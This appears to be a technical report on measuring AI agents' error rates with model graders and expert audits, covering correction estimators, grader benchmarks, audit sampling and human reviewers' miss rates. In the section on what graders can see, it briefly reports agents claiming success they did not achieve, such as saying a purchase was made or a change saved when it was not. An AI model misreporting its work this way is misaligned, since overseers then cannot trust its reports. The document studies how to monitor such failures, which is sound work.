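estimate = grader's rate on all runs − (grader's rate on the expert sample − experts' rate on the same sample)

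Survey statisticians have long called this correction the difference estimator. Suppose experts read 1,000 random logs and find five wrong, the number expected on average. The grader flags 23 of the same logs, so it overcounts by 18, or about 1.8 percentage points. It flagged 2.29% of all the month's logs, so subtracting the overcount gives an estimated error rate of about 0.5%.

The operator doesn't have to know how the grader goes wrong to use this method. The grader can be bad at long logs or at refunds, or favour one writing style, and the estimate is still right on average, because the expert sample contains those mistakes in the same proportions as the month's runs. For this to hold, the expert sample must be drawn at random from the runs the operator wants to measure.

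The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree. In 1,000 logs there are on average 20 false flags and two missed errors, so the correction rests on 22 disagreements. A count of about 22 typically varies by between four and five, which makes the standard error 0.46 percentage points. The experts' own count of five wrong runs typically varies by about two, for a standard error of 0.22 points, so the operator would have gotten a more precise estimate from the expert sample alone. Broadly, plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than the expert sample alone only if more than half of the grader's flags are right. In this example that would require a false positive rate below 0.3%.

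A later version, known as PPI++, fixes this by giving the grader less weight:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (grader's rate on all runs − grader's rate on the expert sample)

Setting λ to one gives the plain version, and setting it to zero ignores the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the value that minimises the variance. With a very large number of graded runs, it is θ(s − p) / [p(1 − p)], where p is the flagged share. Here that is 0.13, which is also the error rate among flagged runs minus the error rate among passed ones (13.1% − 0.2%). The tuned method therefore counts a flag as about an eighth of an error. If experts find six wrong runs in their sample of 1,000, and the grader flagged 30 of those 1,000 runs, the flagged share is 0.71 points higher in the sample than in the whole month. The estimate therefore falls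 by 0.09 points, from 0.60% to 0.51%.

The tuned version has a standard error of 0.21 points, slightly lower than without the grader. The table compares the methods, assuming that experts read 1,000 logs and the grader reads all one million. In the last row, the experts split their reading between flagged and passed logs in the best proportion, worked out earlier.

| Method | Standard error (points) | Random sample of equal precision |
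|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0.22 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.78 | 80 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.46 | 230 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.21 | 1,080 |
| Best split by grader verdict | 0.16 | 1,850 |

The first four rows use the same expert labels, so they differ only in their arithmetic. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the plain version is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no method improves on the tuned version without further assumptions.

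At this error rate, the grader is worth about 80 extra labels when the operator uses it to adjust the count and about 850 when the operator uses it to choose which logs experts read. Choosing the logs helps more because it changes what the experts see, while adjusting the count afterwards can only correct for the sample having a few too many or too few flags.

### How many labels a grader can save

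*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, given a random sample of expert labels and any number of model verdicts, no unbiased method has a lower variance than tuned prediction-powered inference. Even with unlimited model verdicts, the greatest possible saving in expert labels is therefore a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'.

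Their main theorem is that if a grader agrees with experts no more often than the agent is right, then ρ² is at most one half. Such a grader can therefore at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

The running grader meets this condition because it agrees with experts on 97.8% of runs, while the agent is right on 99.5%. A grader that passed every run would agree with experts 99.5% of the time. Compared with that baseline, each true flag adds one agreement and each false flag removes one, so the theorem's condition holds exactly when at least half of the flags are false.

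Put this way, the bound has a short proof for any grader that does better than chance. The squared correlation can be written as

ρ² = [(s − p)/(1 − p)] × [(precision − θ)/(1 − θ)]

The first factor cannot exceed one and the second cannot exceed the precision, so if at most half the flags are right, ρ² is at most one half. When errors are rare and flags are few, ρ² is close to sensitivity times precision, which an operator can calculate by hand. For the grader in the running example, the exact value of ρ² is 0.075, so the possible gain is a factor of 1.08, well short of two.

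Dorner and colleagues measured the gain in practice on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a probability from the grader instead of a verdict helped somewhat. The models are old now, but the theorem concerns how the grader compares with the agent, so progress will increase the gain only if graders improve faster than the agents they grade.

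That could happen where checking a result is much easier than producing it, for example when a program can compare the agent's claim with the database. If the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the agent, it can cut expert reading by at most a factor of 2/ε. To cut it tenfold, the grader in our running example would have to make at most 1,000 mistakes in a million runs, but it makes 21,900. The theorem also assumes that experts read logs at random, which is why splitting their reading by verdict can do better than a factor of 1.08. It also applies to human readers who lack expertise, if they are wrong more often than the agent.

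### Assuming more about the grader

The proof covers methods that are right on average whatever the grader does. An operator can get a more precise estimate by accepting some risk of bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rate together with the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate. It chooses the values that make the observed verdicts most probable (maximum likelihood), but keeps the sensitivity and false positive rate within bounds.

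The bounds come from the expert labels. In the running example, the grader flags three of the roughly five wrong runs in 1,000 random logs, and 20 of the 995 correct ones. Shen and colleagues take the middle 75% of the values that such counts make plausible, which puts sensitivity between 36% and 78% and the false positive rate between 1.6% and 2.6%. The ranges shrink with more labels.

Without the bounds, this calculation is about as precise as tuned prediction-powered inference in large samples. With them, it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike, which is roughly a 5% reduction in typical error. A version that first groups items by the grader's confidence did up to 30% better than the best competing method, mostly when there were few labels. The bounds will sometimes exclude the true values, which biases the estimate. The method also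 assumes that the grader's two rates are the same for every item, or at least within each group. The gains are modest given these extra assumptions, but an operator with very few labels might still want them.

Sometimes the operator only needs to know whether the error rate is below a limit, for example because a contract promises less than 1%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into the share of runs the grader would flag at that error rate. At an error rate of exactly 1%, the grader in the running example would flag 0.6 × 1% + 2% × 99%, or 2.58% of runs. Their test then lowers this threshold to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the grader, so that an agent at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

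If the operator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the lowered threshold would be 2.55%, and the agent would pass easily because the grader flags only 2.29% of its logs. When the rates are measured on 1,000 random expert-labelled logs, the threshold typically falls to about 1.77%, and the same agent fails. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap and find it for every practical method they tried. They also work out when a test using the noisy grader is more likely than a test on expert labels alone to pass an agent whose error rate is below the limit. Their main example uses a failure limit of 25%, where false positives do less damage. At a limit of 1%, an operator with 1,000 expert labels does better to use the labels directly. The agent then passes if experts find four or fewer errors, which happens 44% of the time when the true rate is 0.5%.

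### Carrying a grader's error rates to another agent or month

Rogan–Gladen does poorly in the table, but Lee and colleagues prove that it stays valid when the agent's error rate changes, provided the grader's own two rates stay the same. Suppose the agent gets worse next month and 2% of its runs are wrong. The grader flags 3.16% of runs, and Rogan–Gladen with known rates gives the correct 2%. Prediction-powered inference needs fresh expert labels for every estimate. With last month's labels, the plain version still subtracts an overcount of 1.79 points and gives 1.37%, while the tuned version barely changes with the extra flags and gives 0.61%.

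Reusing the grader's error rates would save a lot of expert time if they were constant across agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) explains why they often won't be, even if the grader never learns which agent it is grading. The grader's mistakes may depend on a log's length, the number of tool calls and the kind of task. Agents produce different logs, so a grader that applies the same method to every log can still have different average error rates for different agents.

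They derive the exact size of the resulting bias. If the calibration set gave rates s and f, but the grader's rates on the new agent are s* and f*, then the corrected error rate is off by

[(1 − θ)(f* − f) + θ(s* − s)] / (s − f)

In the running example, a drop in sensitivity from 60% to 40% makes the estimate only 0.17 percentage points too low. A rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 3% makes it 1.7 points too high, so an agent's error rate appears to be 2.2% when it is 0.5%. If the false positive rate rose only because a new agent's logs are different, the operator might wrongly conclude that the new agent makes errors about four times as often as the old one.

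Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents that suggests much larger changes. Three model graders wrongly marked 12–16% of successful runs as failures in the shortest third of the logs, and 52–82% in the longest third. Long logs may also differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

Comparisons between agents are especially prone to error. Fiedler studied what happens when an evaluator measures a grader's rates, s and f, on one model's answers and uses them to correct the scores of two models. The correction divides any difference in the grader's behaviour between the two by s − f, known as Youden's J, so the resulting error is larger for weak graders. J is 0.58 for the grader in the running example. In Fiedler's test on real biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, one grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on the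 answers of Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on those of Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, the shared correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing anything between them, which requires some of the labelling that sharing was supposed to save.

A grader's error rates can change over time, just as they can when the agent changes. Suppose an update to the grader's underlying model raises its false positive rate from 2% to 2.5%. The corrected error rate jumps from 0.5% to almost 1.4%, although the agent hasn't changed. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest treat sudden rises as suspect. Before they accept that a rise is real, their language model labels the same posts again and experts check the apparent violations that most affect the estimate.

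One remedy would be to measure the grader separately for each type of log. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 types, defined by four lengths, four task families and three levels of tool use. They trusted the grader's measured rates for a type only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the new agent's runs belonged to types that met this requirement, and with 4,800 labels 80% did. If 0.5% of runs were wrong, experts would have to read at least 48,000 random logs to find the 240 failures required, five for each type.

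The other remedy is to keep having experts review a random sample of the new agent's own logs. In a simulation with four agents, the transferred correction was off by up to 24.5 points, even with the grader's exact average error rates, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates from random expert audits had an average bias below 0.3 points for every agent, and their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94% of the time. The data were partly synthetic and the agents failed far more often than once in 200 runs, but the mechanism behind the bias is general and the formula for it is exact.

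### Auditing continuously

The audit that Ameur and colleagues recommend extends prediction-powered inference to logs with unequal chances of selection. Statisticians call it augmented inverse-probability weighting. A statistical model first predicts each run's chance of being wrong from the grader's verdict and the features of the log. Experts then read some logs, each with a chance that the operator has set. The estimate is the average over all runs of

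prediction + (expert verdict − prediction) / chance of audit

where the second part is zero for runs that experts did not read. Suppose the model predicts 13% for flagged runs and 0.2% for passed ones, and experts read one in 20 of the former and one in 1,000 of the latter. A flagged run that turns out to be correct lowers the estimated number of errors by 2.6 (0.13 × 20). A passed run that turns out to be wrong raises it by 998.

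The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the audits correct for their errors. Better predictions only make the estimate more precise. Besides the usual conditions for a probability sample, the method requires that each run's prediction be made without that run's expert verdict.

An operator running such an audit will probably look at the results every day or week, and will be tempted to stop reading, or to raise the alarm, as soon as the interval looks conclusive. Ordinary 95% intervals aren't designed for this, because each has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, and the chance that at least one misses grows with repeated looks. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of 3,000 runs and recalculated the interval after every run. The ordinary interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the streams.

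They replace it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least 95% probability, all contain the true rate. For each possible error rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the audit results, putting half on the true rate being higher and half on its being lower. If the possible rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. At any moment, the interval consists of the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached 20 dollars. An operator can check the interval after every run, change the audit chances in response to the experts' findings, and stop at any time.

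In the simulation, these intervals contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of the streams. At the end of the streams they were wider on average than ordinary intervals, so an operator who plans to look only once a month is better off with the ordinary ones.

The guarantee assumes a constant error rate, which requires that the agent stay unchanged and that requests arrive independently. The operator has to start a new sequence after each update to the agent. Bursts of requests from the same template also break the assumption, so a sequence that treats each run as new evidence will narrow too quickly.

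### Estimating without expert labels

All of these methods need experts. Latent class models are meant to work without them, by treating the truth as unknown and inferring it from several graders' verdicts. Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979.

With three graders, each run gets one of eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the error rate, and each grader's sensitivity and false positive rate. If the graders make their mistakes independently and each is better than chance, the seven shares determine the seven unknowns. Graders that agree more often than chance would predict must be responding to something in common, which in this model is the truth about whether the run was wrong. Two graders aren't enough, because they give only three independent shares for five unknowns.

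These estimates can be wrong when the graders' mistakes are not independent. Suppose the three graders are copies of the grader in the running example and always agree, so they all flag the same 22,900 runs. A model that assumes independence can fit these results perfectly with an error rate of 2.29% and three graders that never make a mistake. Shared blind spots lead to the opposite error. A grader that sees only the log of the misnamed gene query has no reason to flag it, so all three will pass that run and the model will count it as correct.

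Asking one model several times does not solve this problem. In the 2026 version of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez asked seven open-weight models to judge whether 250 answers matched reference answers, ten times each, under three different prompts. Human labels supplied the truth. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten verdicts therefore held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would have held no more than two independent ones.

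Zhang and Martinez then fitted the standard latent class model, which assumes independence. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that a model accepts missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. It also understated the models' combined error rates in every setting, because it equates consistency with accuracy.

The repair adds a parameter for the correlation, which the model estimates from at least five verdicts per item. On the balanced data, its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers contained the true value 90% of the time. But the repair fails if the verdicts on each item are always identical, and it works poorly when a grader accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates. Both datasets also contained many wrong answers to estimate from, about half of one and three quarters of the other, whereas 250 runs at an error rate of 0.5% would contain about one.

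Ameur and colleagues tested three graders with varying degrees of shared error. As the dependence grew, the typical error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.85 to 3.43 points, while a random expert audit of 10% of the runs kept it below one point. An operator can turn the label-free estimate into a range by assuming a limit on how strongly the graders' mistakes depend on each other, but that limit has to come from something other than the verdicts, such as a set of runs that experts have labelled.

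## Controlled experiments on model graders

The model grader in the running example catches 60% of wrong runs and flags 2% of correct ones, but those figures are invented. Researchers measure how well real graders do by giving them runs whose outcome is already known, either because experts have judged the runs or because the researchers planted the errors.

Many of these studies serve people who train agents. A trainer uses a grader to pick out successful runs for the agent to learn from, so the most harmful mistake is to accept a failure. The studies therefore tend to treat success as the positive class. "Precision" is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and "recall" is the share of successful runs that the grader accepted. An operator looking for errors treats failure as the positive class and has to convert these figures. For example, a grader that accepts 83% of successful runs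 wrongly flags the other 17%, so its false positive rate is 17%.

### High accuracy with few errors caught

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models comment on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and then had the same models grade the comments. Human experts reviewed the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, for example because they suggested a wrong fix or described code that wasn't there. Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

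A grader with exactly those rates is right about 90.7% of the comments. A grader that accepts everything is right about 92.5%.

Accuracy becomes even less informative as errors get rarer, and kappa has a similar problem. The grader in the running example has a kappa of 0.58 on a test set in which half the runs are wrong, but only 0.21 on the month's live runs, even though it catches the same share of wrong runs and flags the same share of correct ones. An operator therefore needs to see sensitivity and the false positive rate separately.

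Low sensitivity was already a known problem. According to the summary in *Catching One in Five*, Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude models caught few of the errors in other models' answers, and far fewer than people did. But those models and most of the ones Jain and colleagues tested are old, and neither study used agent runs.

### Newer graders are stricter

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents built on four models. The tasks included shopping, posting on a forum and updating records in office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning to decide whether each run had succeeded. The most precise of the 12 graders tested used GPT-4o, and three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. It also wrongly flagged 16.9% of the successful runs as failures. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*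 (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, shows that this grader accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent, so its sensitivity to failures was between 82% and 95%.

The precision was low mainly because most of the runs had failed. If the grader had the same rates in the running example, more than 99.8% of the runs it accepted would be correct, but fewer than 3% of its flags would be right.

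Newer models make different mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Microsoft experts labelled 140 of the runs, and at least two outside annotators labelled each of the other 106. The researchers ran two older grader designs, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with their original models and again with GPT-5.2. Their own design, the Universal Verifier, writes success criteria for each task and looks for the screenshots most relevant to each one.

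| Grader | Model | Wrong runs flagged (140 runs) | Correct runs flagged (140 runs) | Wrong runs flagged (106 runs) | Correct runs flagged (106 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 55% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% | 72% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 78% | 33% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 93% | 57% | 74% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% | 92% | 31% |

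In all four comparisons, the newer model caught more wrong runs and also flagged more correct ones. The leniency that Jain and colleagues measured therefore seems specific to particular models and instructions rather than typical of model graders.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (late 2026) reports similar results. Graders built on GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models predicted success with a precision of 77–89%, but they recognised only 35–65% of the successes and wrongly flagged the rest. This low share is partly due to the choice of threshold. Kev-4B, a model that gives a score, recognised 88.0% of successes at its default threshold, with a precision of 65.3%. Raising the threshold until precision reached 81.8% cut the recognised successes to 29.3%. A fairer comparison uses the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, which was about 0.89 for Kev-4B and 0.93 for Claude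 Opus.

A strict grader suits trainers, who can discard good runs without much harm, but it makes the raw count of flags useless to an operator whose agent rarely errs. With the Universal Verifier's rates on the 106 runs, a grader in the running example would flag about 313,000 runs, and only 1.5% of the flags would be right. The grader could still help choose logs for experts to read. With the best split of 1,000 readings between flagged and passed runs, the standard error would be 0.17 points, about the same as with the original grader, because few errors would be left among the passed runs.

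Some of these false flags may be errors that the experts missed. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and considered eight to be failures. Their outside annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, nearly always from success to failure. The annotators may have noticed real mistakes or been swayed by a confident explanation.

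### What the grader can see

Lù and colleagues read the cases in which the GPT-4o grader wrongly accepted a run, and found that it often relied on the agent's own account of what had happened. In one case, a user wanted to see the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had opened the right one. The grader had no screenshot and accepted the agent's claim. In another case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, but the agent put it in the cart and stopped. The grader wrote that the agent had purchased it.

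*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a grader's performance depends on what it can see. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, did office chores, such as updating a savings report, in a simulated store of personal data. The researchers assembled 637 pairs of runs, each a clean run and a version of it with a planted fault. The 13 kinds of fault included invented claims and changes that silently failed to save. Every grader ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

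| Grader | What it could inspect | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Final message | 51% | 68% |
| Gandalf | Final records | 52% | 43% |
| Archipelago | Changes in the records | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Log and final records | 78% | 42% |
| Autorubric | Final message and full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Final records and full log | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | Log and final records | 97% | 2% |

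The grader that read only the final message flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Giving it the log raised its sensitivity by 33 percentage points and cut its false positive rate by 55.

But the full log didn't help when a change silently failed to save and the agent confirmed it anyway, as in the quiet-room booking. Autorubric and Gandalf still flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Gandalf could also inspect the records, so access to them wasn't enough. Archipelago, which compares the records before and after the run, separated faulty from clean runs perfectly for this kind of fault but did poorly on most others.

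Sauron, the researchers' own design, compares the log with the records. One model searches both with small queries, proposes claims such as "the account lookup returned $1,832.48", and notes where each value appears. A separate step looks up that location and rejects the claim if it doesn't match. Sauron can use only claims that pass this check to support a verdict. In a test on 860 criteria, removing access to the log lowered Sauron's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.15. Removing the checking step lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

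If Sauron's rates held in the running example, a fifth of its flags would be right, compared with 13% for the original grader. The improvement would be much larger when using the flags to choose which logs experts read. With the best split between flagged and passed logs, 1,000 expert readings would give an estimate as precise as about 10,400 random ones, because only 150 wrong runs would remain among the passed logs. At the study's 21 cents per run, grading the whole month would cost about $210,000, so an operator might prefer to grade a random part of it.

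Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on real failures by agents that operate phones and computers. After each run, its grader inspected the screen, files and databases as the agent had left them. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, this grader flagged 92.3% of failed runs and 12.1% of successful ones. A grader that looked once at the recorded run flagged 84.6% of failed runs and 30.3% of successful ones. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, inspection raised the share of failed runs flagged from 72.1% to 86.1%, but also raised the share of successful runs flagged from 25.0% to 28.7%.

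These figures count "undecided" as a flag. The VeriCUA grader returned "undecided" on 18% of the phone runs and was right on 95.1% of the rest. On the desktop runs, it returned "undecided" on 22% and was right on 88.7% of the rest. An operator could treat the undecided runs as a separate stratum and sample them at a higher rate for expert review.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model grader with programs that read an application's exact state. On 120 runs, human annotators agreed with the programs 113 times and with the model grader 95 times. Model graders that lack such a program do better with tools for gathering their own evidence. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), these tools improved the results of all four additional models tested on most of the sampled task areas, which covered search, files and presentations.

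Grading programs also make mistakes. The official checks for the tasks in AgentRewardBench rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. One check accepted only the words "Acadia National Park" and would reject a full sentence giving the same answer. Such errors could affect the VeriCUA figures, which treat the verdicts of each benchmark's official programs as correct.

The operator also has to compare the agent's work with the records soon after the run, or save a copy of them, because later changes can hide an error or make it look like there was one. This comparison can't catch errors that changed no records, such as the misnamed gene query.

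### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a task into separate criteria, and a good one gives the grader facts it would otherwise lack. *APEX-Agents* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to grade agents' final outputs against task-specific rubrics. Experts judged 747 criteria without seeing the model's grades. The model wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria the outputs met, and the published figures imply that it wrongly accepted a little over 1% of those they didn't.

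These results are among the best for any grader, but they are hard to achieve on live traffic. For example, one of Sanayei and colleagues' criteria is that the stored savings goal is $20,000. Writing such a criterion requires knowing the right answer, which an operator rarely knows for a live request.

A model can write the rubric from the request instead. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the Universal Verifier's gain in agreement with experts. Early rubrics often contained "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never stated, which made the grader reject good runs. They also found that when a model writes and applies a rubric in one step, it tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did, so they have it write the rubric before it sees the run. A rubric can also have too few categories. *Catching One in Five* reports on a grader that detected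 ordering errors but had no category to record them in.

A grader can have a low error rate per criterion but a high one per run. On 100 ordinary runs with 2,586 human-labelled criteria, Sauron caught 97% of the unmet criteria and wrongly flagged about 2.7% of the met ones. With an average of 26 criteria per run, about half of all flawless runs would fail if false flags were independent and one flag were enough to fail a run. Most false flags came from Sauron applying a criterion more literally than the annotators did, so an operator could reduce them by clarifying the wording or ignoring trivial criteria.

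### Locating errors in a log

Some benchmarks test whether the grader can locate an error as well as detect it. For TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues had four annotators with debugging experience mark 841 errors in 148 logs and sort them into 21 categories. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and category of 18% of the errors in research logs and 5% of those in software logs. Models did worse on longer logs, and some logs were too long for three of the eight models to process.

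Sanayei and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sauron got 44% right on the research logs and 10% on the software logs. TRAIL's own grader, which reads the log in a single pass, got 22% and 4% with the same model. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the grader searched the log. Even a grader that can find the right step often misnames the error. On the software logs, Sauron located 43% of the faulty steps but got only 10% right.

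Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Sanayei and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of marked errors that the grader finds. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of the grader's reported locations that are correct. A grader that reported every step as faulty would score 100% by the first definition and about 29% by the second.

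TRAIL can't provide a false positive rate for whole runs either, because 144 of its 148 logs contain at least one error. Many of these errors are formatting slips or detours that don't necessarily make the final result wrong.

Newer tests also show that locating errors is difficult. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked models to find the decisive step in runs that had failed, and accepted answers up to three steps too early. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and four other models were right 40–44% of the time on average, and 13–23% of the time on a set of hard software tasks. An operator can estimate an error rate without locating each error in the log, but a grader that points to the wrong step may waste the time of the expert who checks its flag.

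### Combining graders

Combining graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. All but a few of Jain and colleagues' 14 graders caught at most about a quarter of the invalid comments. If graders with that catch rate made mistakes independently, all 14 would miss the same invalid comment only 2% of the time. In fact, more than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14, and no voting rule can catch a comment that no grader flagged.

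A majority vote of the 14 graders caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, no better than a typical single grader. A rule that rejected a comment whenever four graders objected caught 30.9% and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the valid comments, but the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number. Majority voting was also sensitive to missing verdicts. Graders often broke the required format, which left 9.7% of verdicts missing. The majority vote's worst error in estimating a writer's share of valid comments was 14.8 percentage points before the researchers repaired the data and 4.8 afterwards.

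Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less information. Zhang and Martinez found that ten verdicts from one model contain less information than two independent verdicts.

A grader may also favour agents built on its own model family. *CARE* (2026) cites earlier work in which models overrated answers from their own family, and warns that such biases can compound when several graders vote. Agent runs provide weaker evidence of this bias. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, only one of 30 comparisons showed a clear difference between how graders treated GPT-4o's runs and other agents' runs, about as many as chance would produce. In APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash graded its own output on 84 criteria and wrongly accepted one. That sample is too small to rule out a modest bias, but a large one seems unlikely.

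A grader can treat all agents alike and still make the same mistakes they do. If an agent and the grader misread a refund rule in the same way, the grader will approve the error, whichever agent made it. Tests for favouritism can't detect this because they compare how the grader treats different agents. The comments that all 14 graders wrongly accepted are better evidence of shared mistakes, although some may have been hard to judge from the material provided.

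### How the validation sample changes the score

A grader's measured precision can depend heavily on which runs an operator tests it on, and past incidents and difficult cases are a natural choice. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (October 2026) tested an automatic scorer that flags answers containing unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists made up for the study. When users had simply asked the model to reconsider, the scorer's precision was .667 on a sample of 81 hard cases and .958 (23 of 24 flags correct) on a representative sample.

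The second figure is based on few flags, and its 95% interval runs from .80 to .99. The pattern is similar across all six ways of prompting the models.

| Sample | Answers | Share with an unsupported claim | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 550 | 31% | 66% | 14% | 68% |
| Representative | 288 | 43% | 97% | 11% | 87% |

Precision would have been somewhat higher on the representative sample even if the scorer's error rates had been the same on both samples, because unsupported claims were more common there. But sensitivity also rose, from 66% on the hard sample to 97% on the representative one, because the hard sample contained more answers that were difficult to classify.

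If an operator corrects results from ordinary runs using the scorer's sensitivity and false positive rate on hard cases, the estimate could be worse than with no correction. The scorer flagged 48% of the representative answers. Correcting that share with the hard-case rates gives an error rate of 66%, whereas the reference labels give 43%. Those labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so they aren't ground truth, but the comparison uses the same reference for both samples.

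An overall figure from a representative sample can still hide differences between kinds of run. The scorer's overall F1 score was .916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. The lowest and highest rates are based on only 38 and 21 answers respectively, and the study could not establish that the true rates differed.

Hard cases are useful for finding out how a grader fails and for comparing two versions of it. An operator still needs a probability sample of its own runs to learn how often the grader fails on live traffic.

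### Planted errors and naturally occurring ones

Tests with planted errors include only the kinds of error that researchers thought of. Sanayei and colleagues' test has 49 pairs for each of 13 kinds of fault, but nobody knows how common each kind is in live use. This matters because a grader's sensitivity depends on the mix of errors. For example, a grader that catches 95% of false confirmations and 10% of wrong counts would have a sensitivity of 52.5% on a test with equal numbers of both. In live use, its sensitivity would be 27% if four in five errors were wrong counts and the rest were false confirmations.

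Planted errors also leave evidence that the researcher knows about. A naturally occurring error may leave no evidence in the log, or it may depend on a fact outside the log, such as what a customer meant by an ambiguous request. Benchmarks of real failures are less artificial, but they count an error only if an expert or a program noticed it. If neither did, the run is labeled correct, and a grader gets credit for missing the error and a false positive for catching it.

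The agents in these tests also fail much more often than one run in 200. As agents improve, obvious errors may disappear first, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be hard for graders to detect. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* looked for a relationship between an agent's success rate and how often graders accept its failures, but four agents were too few to establish one.

The tests are too small to measure the false positive rate precisely enough to correct a live count. Sauron flagged about 2% of 637 clean runs. Even if those runs were a random sample of live traffic, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2% to 3.4%.

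## Controlled experiments on human reviewers

Experts make mistakes, but most tests of model graders treat experts' verdicts as correct, and so do the methods for correcting a grader's count. Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting errors in material and counting how many the reviewers find.

### How many planted errors people find

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI, and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error,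 and that 35–45% sent the wrong drafts unedited. Only one doctor caught all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts on average.

These figures imply that at least a fifth of the doctors edited each wrong draft but left the error in. An operator therefore can't assume that someone who edited an agent's output also checked it.

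Nine in ten of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. Biro and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, and suggest that the doctors grew less vigilant because most drafts were fine. But all 20 worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have missed in a colleague's drafts.

People also miss many errors when no AI is involved. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs with planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs. Without AI help, the developers found a median of half the problems, even though they could run the programs and their tests.

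In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

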